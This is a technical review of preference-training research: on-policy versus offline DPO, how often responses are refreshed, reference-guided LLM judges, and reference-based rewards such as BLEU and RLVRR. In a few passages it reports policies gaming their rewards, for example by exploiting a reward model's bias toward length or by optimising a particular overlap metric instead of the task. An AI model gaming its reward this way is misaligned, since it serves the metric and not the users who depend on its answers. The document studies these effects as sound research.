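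*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* adds an argument for new labels. If good responses are rare under the starting model, most of its pairs say little about them. A first batch of labels moves the policy to a place where good responses are more common, so the second batch is more informative, and so on. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labelled pairs needed to bring the policy's parameters within an error $\varepsilon$ of the target is

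$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$C$ grows as the starting model covers the target less well, and $R$ limits how far away the target can be. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs in the worst case and on-policy training needs about 3,900. The proof assumes a simplified policy, large batches and an evaluator whose labels follow the true preferences. With a biased judge, the policy would converge just as quickly, but to the judge's preferences.

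These theories seem to contradict Tang and colleagues, who rejected coverage as an explanation. But their shuffled dataset covered only the responses that one online policy had written during its training. A policy that learns from those responses in a different order may change in a different way and start writing responses that no pair covers. That would be consistent with the result, though neither theory predicts that order matters. In the simplified model behind the formulas, the loss on a given set of pairs has a single minimum, which does not depend on their order.

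### How often the responses need refreshing

If slightly stale pairs do no harm, developers might not need to sample from the policy at every update. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters using semi-online DPO, with refresh intervals $s$ of up to 100 updates. Offline DPO used responses that the starting model had written before training, so these too were on-policy at first.

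The researchers used mathematics problems, where a program compared final answers with the known solutions, and real users' requests to ChatGPT, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, both judged by versions of GPT-4.

| New responses | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
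|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

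In mathematics, a policy that learned from responses up to 100 updates old did as well as one that always used new responses. The refreshed runs differed by no more than about one and a half points on MATH-500, where the standard errors are a little over one point.

Chat training needed more frequent refreshes. At $s = 100$ the runs were too unstable to use, perhaps because 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts, so the policy trained about three times on the same responses. Refreshing every 10 updates kept nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval but less than half of it on Arena-Hard, where it scored 7 points below fully online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues say semi-online and online training perform similarly, which is fair for Arena-Hard at an interval of 5 but overstates the similarity at an interval of 10.

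In the mathematics runs, the researchers also replaced the frozen starting model with a recent copy of the policy in semi-online and online DPO, but not in offline DPO. This change may account for some of the five-point gap on MATH-500. It can't account for all of it, because GRPO reached 58.1 with a fixed starting model. The chat runs give the cleaner comparison between online and offline data because their starting model stayed fixed throughout.

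The gains were also narrow, because fresh responses improved what the evaluator rewarded but did not protect other abilities. Online DPO on the chat requests alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses to those requests grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, so the researchers corrected for length when choosing checkpoints.

### The case for offline data

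Replacing the starting model, the second change in the mathematics runs, is central to the strongest challenge to online training. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that offline data can match online data if developers change the training objective.

Liu and colleagues start from prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes, so they may treat a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues assume that people similarly misjudge how likely a model is to produce a given response. They argue that training data serves people best when it follows these *perceived* probabilities. Responses sampled from the current policy match them more closely than old data does, which would explain why online training works better. But developers could also select data from any source to imitate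 human perception.

In practice they make two changes to DPO, GRPO or a similar method:

1. Every $k$ updates, replace the starting model with the policy as it stood just before the latest update.
2. For each token, compute the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under that copy, and limit the ratio to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before computing the loss. A token outside the range stops contributing to the update.

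Standard GRPO already limits such ratios, and Liu and colleagues prove that this limit is a special case of their selection rule. They call the modified methods humanline variants.

They tested the variants on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Gemma 2 with 27 billion. The online and offline data used the same prompts, and the same reward model labelled both. Besides DPO and GRPO, they used KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the uncorrected rates in brackets.

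| Policy and method | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| Llama 8B, KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |
| Gemma 27B, DPO, data from Gemma 9B | 56.6 (45.2) | 67.5 (61.4) | 66.5 (74.2) |
| Gemma 27B, DPO, data from Llama 8B | 48.6 (32.4) | 56.3 (44.5) | 66.5 (74.2) |

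By the length-controlled rate, the changes close the gap between offline and online labels in the first four rows. The offline GRPO run also took less than a sixth as long as the online run. By the uncorrected rate, however, the online policy is ahead in every row. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled rates are probably the better guide, but the uncorrected difference of 13 points for the 27-billion-parameter policy is hard to dismiss.

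The method fails in the last row, where a much weaker model had written the data. The humanline variant improved on ordinary offline training there but still finished 10 points behind. Liu and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the responses helps predict this. Training on the quarter of the data with the lowest values, from −1.03 to −0.36 (an average probability of roughly 36% to 70% per token), gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Offline data therefore works when the policy might plausibly have written it, which is close to what Tang and colleagues found when they varied who wrote the responses.

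Two features of the chat experiments make them an easier test for offline data. The "online" runs generated new responses only about every 32 updates, because Liu and colleagues got worse results from sampling at every step. Each run also used about 10,000 pairs, or some 300 updates, so a fixed dataset had little time to go out of date. By comparison, Tang and colleagues trained for at least 4,000 updates in their main experiments.

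In a separate mathematics experiment, a small Qwen model trained with GRPO did significantly worse when it sampled its responses in large batches every 64 updates than in the online run. With the humanline changes, it matched the online run at 59.3% accuracy on MATH-500. This supports infrequent sampling, but the policy still learned from its own recent responses.

The explanation from human perception has much less support than the method. Prospect theory comes from experiments with money, while tests of the method did not measure how people perceive a model's probabilities and used GPT-4.1 to judge the chat results. Replacing the starting model accounted for most of the improvement, and the limit on ratios for the rest. Both changes could work for ordinary reasons of optimization even if the psychology is wrong. Part of the effect that earlier comparisons attributed to stale data may have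 come from keeping the starting model fixed.

### When fresh labels help, and when they add little

Fresh responses help most when the available dataset is unlike anything the policy would write. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own responses and then repeated the process with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on its own responses improved the model in 10 of 14 settings, while the smaller model's responses added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes this difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, although the smaller model may also have written weaker ones.

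Online data also has an advantage in training without preference pairs. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly by fine-tuning it on its own outputs. When the data was continually resampled, the reasoning became much shorter and accuracy held, whereas a fixed dataset shortened it only slightly and accuracy dropped substantially. This agrees with most of Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning results, in which the online policy kept its lead without a contrastive loss.

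Any gain also depends on whether the evaluator can still judge the new responses. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data, and the policy's win rate eventually fell. Sampling more often would not have fixed this, because the same preference model would have labeled the new responses.

Fresh labels add little when the best responses are already in the dataset. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear gain from online training when the highest-reward responses lay within the range of the offline data. This may explain the Chatbot Arena results, though Tang and colleagues did not establish why that dataset behaved differently. Fresh labels also add little in short runs on data to which the starting model already assigns high probability, provided the objective suits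 offline data.

Refreshing responses at every update brings little more gain than refreshing them every few updates. The safe interval depends on the task and can vary widely even for the same starting model, from 5 or 10 updates in chat to 100 in mathematics.

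## Giving the judge a reference answer

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known solution, and this check stays reliable however much the policy changes. A request for advice or a summary has no single solution, so developers usually use a reference-free judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave the judge one good answer to each prompt to consult when choosing between two responses. They measured whether this made the judge more accurate, then trained two policies on its choices.

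### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Earlier researchers had already put references into judges' prompts, with modest results. One such prompt, from the judge benchmark LLMBar, lists general rules for judging and places a reference at the end, without explaining how to use it. Adding a reference written by GPT-4o raised judges' average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. References that the judges wrote themselves raised it to 73.3%, only 0.7 points less than those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

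Shi and colleagues suspected that judges were treating the reference as background material. In their RefEval prompt, they describe it as an effective and factually correct response and tell the judge to check each response's facts against it, especially numbers. The judge should also work out how the reference succeeds and compare how closely each response matches it. Content that goes beyond the reference counts against a response. In the rest of the prompt, they ask for brevity and close attention to the instruction, much as they do in their reference-free prompt.

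Their other prompt, RefMatch, mainly asks the judge to pick the response closer to the reference in meaning and style. To discourage simple word matching, it also tells the judge not to count shared wording if the response doesn't follow the instruction.

Explicit guidance may not fully explain the gains. A prompt from another benchmark, HREF, also tells the judge to compare responses with the reference on three of its five criteria, but with that prompt, adding the reference raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 74.8%. When Shi and colleagues combined RefEval with LLMBar-style rules, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 79.1% for RefEval alone. The wording clearly matters, but they did not test which of RefEval's instructions account for its higher accuracy.

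### How much more accurate the judges became

The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 1,385 pairs of responses that people had labelled, each in both orders. The pairs came from five datasets: two from LLMBar and one each from HREF, MT-Bench (conversations) and InstruSum (summaries written to detailed instructions). In LLMBar's adversarial set, the worse response has an appealing tone or layout but departs from the instruction. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table gives accuracy in percent.

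| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | Adversarial pairs | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, basic | no | 72.3 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| HREF, basic | no | 72.5 | 54.0 | 76.5 |
| Shi and colleagues' own | no | 73.7 | 67.8 | 70.9 |
| LLMBar | yes | 74.0 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| HREF | yes | 74.8 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| RefMatch | yes | 77.7 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1 | 74.9 | 76.7 |

The fairest test of the reference's effect compares RefEval with the team's own reference-free prompt, because the two share most of their wording. The difference is 5.4 points, but it varies a lot by dataset. On MT-Bench, RefEval barely beat HREF's basic prompt, which had no reference.

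Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 60.1% with the basic LLMBar prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Most of the smaller model's gain came from better instructions, since it had already reached 72.3% with the team's reference-free prompt. The reference added the remaining 5.2 points. One judge, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, did slightly worse with RefEval (82.4%) than without a reference (83.3%).

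The published results for individual judges also don't quite match the overall figures. The individual results average 75.8% for the reference-free prompt and 80.0% for RefEval, so by this count the reference added 4.2 points instead of 5.4.

References that GPT-4o wrote itself raised its accuracy only slightly, from 86.8% to 87.6%. To see whether better references would help, an expert edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial pairs without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on all 319 adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs. But Shi and colleagues had picked the 23 from pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the edits could correct wrong verdicts but had little chance of overturning right ones. Three other judges improved by a similar amount, and the selection matters less for them.

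### What the accuracy figures imply for training

If a judge's errors were random, the factor $2q-1$ would convert these accuracies into the strength of the training signal.

| Prompt | Accuracy $q$ | Signal $2q-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, basic | 72.3% | 0.446 |
| Shi and colleagues' own, without a reference | 73.7% | 0.474 |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 0.582 |

By this measure, a gain of 5.4 points in accuracy makes the signal 23% stronger. The calculation is only illustrative, because judges' errors are not random. With the basic LLMBar prompt, Mistral 7B chose the right response 47% of the time, which gives a signal of −0.06. This is below chance, so some feature of the worse responses must have biased its choices toward them.

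The accuracies also come from pairs that other models wrote, and a judge may do better or worse on the policy's own responses. In the training experiment, each label depended on several comparisons and paired the best of five responses with the worst. Such pairs are usually easier to judge than two responses of similar quality.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by having the same models answer questions and grade other models' answers to them. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions about business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect.

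In one of the tests, a judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If the correct response comes first in half of the pairs, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa equals $2q-1$, the same factor as before. The table separates questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

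| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
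| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge was much worse on questions it could not answer itself. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to about 65% accuracy, and a human-written reference raised this to over 91%. A reference written by the judge helped on questions it could answer, but made no difference or did harm on the others, because the reference repeated the judge's mistake.

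A judge's overall accuracy can hide this weakness. GPT-4o answered 75% of the MT-Bench questions correctly, so most of its verdicts were on questions it understood. During training, the errors would fall mainly on the hardest prompts. The problem is worst when a model judges its own responses, because it grades least reliably on the prompts it most needs to learn from. A reference answer from a stronger model should help most in this setup, which Shi and colleagues used for training.

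### Training on reference-guided labels

They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already post-trained, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had only fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts were 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote a reference for each one at a total cost of about $40. Training then went as follows:

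1. Fine-tune the policy to imitate the references.
2. Sample five responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned policy.
3. Let a copy of the fine-tuned policy act as judge and compare every pair among the five, with the reference in view.
4. Average each response's results, then pair the best response with the worst.
5. Train the policy with DPO on these pairs, going through them once.

Five responses make 10 pairs, so the 60,000 prompts required 600,000 judgements. That total implies that the judge saw each pair in only one order, whereas the accuracy tests used both. Some position bias may therefore have entered the labels.

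Shi and colleagues call the process self-improvement because no outside model labels the responses. But the policy still depends on a stronger model for the references, which it first imitates and then uses to judge responses.

For comparison, they changed only the evaluator. One run used the same judge without a reference, and another used ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Two more runs scored each response by its overlap with the reference, which other researchers also use as a reward in reinforcement learning. One used ROUGE, which counts shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. The other used BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent words as lists of numbers, so it can give credit for synonyms.

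The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, both of which compare the policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no imitation | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
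| Imitation, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with the reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval beat the reference-free judge in all four columns, by 5.6, 4.9, 4.9 and 2.3 points. On Arena-Hard, each score is uncertain by two points or more in either direction, so Qwen's 2.3-point gain could be chance. The AlpacaEval scores have margins of error below one point. But the table has only one result per method, and a second training run might have come out differently.

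Showing the judge the reference accounted for a small part of the total improvement. On AlpacaEval, training Llama to imitate the references raised its score from 25.0 to 53.9, DPO with the reference-free judge added another 13.6 points, and showing the judge the reference added the last 5.6. The reference-free judge also benefited indirectly from the references, since it was a copy of the policy that had learned to imitate them.

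The overlap scores used the same references as RefEval but did much worse, especially on AlpacaEval, where they also did worse than the judge without a reference. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore uses the prompt, and word overlap can be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. If the reference says "Do not take it with alcohol", ROUGE gives "Do take it with alcohol" a high score and "Avoid drinking while on this medicine" a zero. On Arena-Hard, though, Llama's result with BERTScore was within a point of its result with the reference-free judge, so even a crude comparison with a good answer provides some useful signal.

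RefEval did about as well as ArmoRM, scoring slightly lower on one measure and higher on the others. This may be the most practical result for developers who have good answers but no preference data, because they could train a policy without first building a reward model.

### Labels from a single moment, scores from other judges

The judge labeled all the pairs at the start of the DPO stage. The responses were on-policy then, but DPO ran for about 940 updates (60,000 pairs in batches of 64) without new responses. The experiment therefore tests whether a reference improves a fixed batch of labels. It does not show whether the advantage would last in an online loop.

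A reference would suit an online loop in that it depends only on the prompt, so developers can write it once and reuse it for every later response. The large gap between online and offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments suggests that refreshing the responses could matter more than the reference did here, although the two studies used different evaluators and training recipes.

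The final scores also have a weakness because they come from LLM judges (GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard). DeepSeek-V3, whose answers served as references, scores 84.8 and 94.9 on these benchmarks. RefEval favours responses that resemble DeepSeek-V3's, so a policy could gain points by learning stylistic habits that the benchmark judges score highly. Shi and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained policies that would separate better content from a more appealing style.

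### Weaker references

The team repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, to check whether the method needs references from a top model.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini references: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Then DPO with the reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
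| Then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

With the weaker references, RefEval led the reference-free judge by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Oddly, the lead on Arena-Hard grew when the references got worse. This seems to be because the reference-free judge added only 1.0 point there, compared with 11.6 in the DeepSeek-V3 run. If it had added 11.6 again, RefEval would have led by 6 points. The paper does not explain the difference, and without repeated runs it would be unwise to treat 16.6 points as the typical benefit of a reference.

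The choice of reference model also affected the imitation stage, so the table does not isolate its effect on the judge, but a separate test of accuracy does. Without a reference, Llama 3.1 70B's judgments matched people's on 83.2% of pairs from four of the datasets. References from GPT-4o raised this to 85.6%, those from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 85.0%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Tulu model to 83.4%. A small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, improved by about two points with either of the weaker sources. Mediocre references can evidently still help a weak judge, but they do little to improve a judge that is more capable than the model that wrote them.

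### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges incorrect reference answers, which could be worse than no reference at all. The judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones because they conflicted with the reference. References unrelated to the question did not have this effect, so a nearly right reference can do more harm than an irrelevant one, which the judge can more easily ignore.

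MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer has a sign error in an otherwise correct method, so it gives an area of 0 and states that the triangle does not exist. In preference training, a judge that follows this reference would label a response with the same error as better than a correct one.

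Judges do not always follow the reference, however. Sometimes they overrode a wrong one and graded the response correctly. Lee (2026) studied such conflicts by replacing a correct reference with a wrong name and checking whether judges still graded by the reference given. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The same conflict could arise when the reference is correct but the judge's knowledge is out of date. But human references produced large gains on questions that judges had answered wrongly, which suggests that judges usually follow a correct reference.

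Careful checking can prevent much of the harm. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as expert-written references once people had confirmed they were correct, so Krumdick and colleagues recommend at least verifying generated references. In their tests, Qwen 2.5 7B given high-quality references agreed with the analysts more often than GPT-4o given model-generated ones. Shi and colleagues spent $40 generating 60,000 references, and having people verify that many would cost far more.

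### Good answers that differ from the reference

A correct reference can still mislead the judge, because many prompts have more than one good answer. Suppose a parent asks for a science experiment to do at home with an eight-year-old. The reference describes a volcano made with vinegar and baking soda. Response A suggests growing beans in the light and in the dark, and explains clearly what to compare. Response B suggests the volcano, but its steps are muddled. People would probably choose A, but a judge looking for similarity to the reference might choose B.

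In a simplified form, the judge's score might be

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + w \cdot \text{similarity to the reference}$$

where $w$ is the weight that the judge gives to similarity. If A has a quality of 8 and a similarity of 0.1, and B has 6 and 0.8, the judge picks B whenever $w$ is above about 2.9. RefMatch asks for a large $w$. RefEval asks the judge to weigh other things too, but its rule against content beyond the reference could still penalize a response for adding a useful safety warning.

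The error is a bias, because the same reference affects every comparison for that prompt. All 10 verdicts on a set of five responses would lean towards volcanoes, and so would the verdicts of several different judges. References raised the 11 judges' average agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%. Higher agreement is good when the reference is a fair standard, but when the reference is too narrow, the judges will tend to make the same mistake and a majority vote will not correct it.

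The accuracy tests probably understate this problem. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open-ended questions, partly because they are more subjective, and kept only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. Krumdick and colleagues deliberately used questions with one right answer. RefEval had almost no advantage over the best prompt without a reference on MT-Bench, which includes writing and role play and comes closest to testing open-ended requests.

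GPT-4o sorted the benchmark prompts by type, and for both trained policies RefEval clearly beat the reference-free judge on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder for open-ended tasks and takes more post-training than the Qwen model had received. Narrow references could also explain Qwen's smaller gain, but not why Llama did well. Nobody measured whether the policies' answers became less varied.

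Having the judge compare each pair separately with references from three different models and take the majority verdict raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% to 82.2%. Five references brought it to 82.3%. Prompts that showed three references at once did worse than RefEval with one. These tests used the same datasets, in which people mostly agree on the better response, so the results are weak evidence about creative requests. In the training experiment, voting over three references would have raised the number of judgements from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

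## Rewards computed directly from reference answers

Shi and colleagues wrote a version of RefEval in which an LLM judge grades a single response against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. Each grade requires another call to a language model. Counting the words a response shares with the reference takes almost no computation, but it produced weaker policies than RefEval when the team used it to label a fixed batch of responses. Other researchers have used reference-based scores as the reward for every new response during online training.

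### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU is a formula from 2002 for grading machine translations. It measures how many of a response's word sequences also occur in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that the reference contains. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

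where $c$ is the number of words in the response and $r$ the number in the reference. The factor $B$ lowers the score of short responses.

Suppose the reference is "The last train leaves at nine tonight".

| Response | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $B$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last train leaves at ten tonight | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| The last train leaves | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
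| No trains leave after nine this evening | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

The false answer wins, a fragment that omits the time comes second, and the correct answer in other words gets nothing. (In practice, developers smooth the counts so that one missing match doesn't wipe out the whole score, but the order here stays the same.)

BLEU does better on longer responses than this example suggests. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, using references from five language models. The response people preferred had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. Two reward models matched people's preferences in 76.7% and 77.6% of pairs, and choosing the longer response did so in 65.1%. In one pair, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the right figure and the same language headings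 as the reference scored 0.18, and the one with a wrong figure scored 0.10. Responses from different models usually differ in many ways at once, which probably explains why a measure as crude as BLEU often picks the better one.

BLEU's agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct expressions can look quite different.

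### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO, scoring eight responses to each prompt by BLEU. They used the 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the starting model's responses scored lowest on BLEU. For comparison, they used the same prompts to train policies with an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of BLEU, and to fine-tune others on the references. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

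| Policy | Starting model | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, as many updates as GRPO | GRPO with BLEU | GRPO with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU rewards performed nearly as well as the reward model. The BLEU scores contributed to this result, since random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. But fine-tuning on the references for the same number of updates beat training with BLEU on both Qwen models, so a developer who already has the references may not need reinforcement learning to use them.

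Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter policies without knowing which policy wrote which response. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's response as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%, preferring the response from the reward model's policy in the remaining 47.5%. On factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained policy scored slightly higher than the reward model's policy on two sets of questions and matched it on a third.

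The choice of prompts and references affected the results more than the choice between BLEU and the reward model. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which was lower than its score before training. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached only 34.6. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512, so it may have had little chance of matching them. References from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's.

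A policy can also learn to score well on the particular reward formula instead of learning the task. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a small model to answer spoken questions, using BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR (another overlap measure) as the reward. Training on each measure gave the best score on that measure, but usually worse scores on the others.

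BLEU suits tasks where good answers tend to share wording and layout, and where the references are about as long as the answers should be. It is a poor choice where an answer's correctness depends on a single word or number.

### Checking keywords and style

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, score only selected parts of the reference. They call their method RLVRR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini prepares a set of checks for each prompt:

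1. It lists the key points that an answer should address.
2. For each key point, it picks short keywords from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of the text.
3. It writes three to six small Python programs that test style, such as length, number of paragraphs or use of headings, and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1.

During training, ordinary code applies these checks, with no language model involved. For each key point, it lists the keywords in the order in which they appear in the reference, does the same for the response, and finds the longest sequence that occurs in both lists in the same order (other keywords may come in between). With $M$ key points, the content reward is

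$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{L_m}{\max(a_m, b_m)}$$

where $L_m$ is the length of that shared sequence, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the numbers of keywords in the two lists, counting repeats. The style reward is the total weight of the style checks that the response passes. The final reward is the average of the two. Each prompt has three references, and the best match counts for each key point.

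In the train example, suppose the keywords are "last train" and "nine". The false answer contains the first and the correct paraphrase contains the second, so both get a content reward of 0.5. This is fairer than BLEU, which scored the false answer far higher, but it still doesn't distinguish the two. If "nine" were the only keyword, the correct answer would get 1 and the false one 0. The reward therefore depends heavily on which keywords GPT-4o-mini picks. Even with good keywords, the method misses negation, since "The last train does not leave at nine tonight" gets the full content reward.

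Dividing by the length of the longer list discourages padding. A response that mentions "last train" and "nine" twice each has four keywords while the reference has two, so its score drops to 0.5. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords found anywhere in the response, the policy produced very long responses that included more of them. Its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 achieved with no content reward.

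### How RLVRR compared

The main experiments trained policies on 10,000 prompts. The table shows averages over five benchmarks of chat and instruction following, each from three runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
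| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR has the highest average for every policy. It beats imitation trained on ten times as much data by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, though Jiang and colleagues call the difference substantial, and the larger imitation run scored higher on some benchmarks. Its lead over imitation on the same 10,000 prompts is more convincing, at 3.2 to 4.4 points.

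RLVRR led the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points. For the two Qwen policies, the lead came mainly from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response follows explicit instructions, many of them about format. RLVRR led by 3.6 to 5.6 points on these two benchmarks, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The style checks may help in particular with such instructions, though removing them lowered the smaller policy's scores by only 2.8 points on average, while removing the content reward lowered them by 13.

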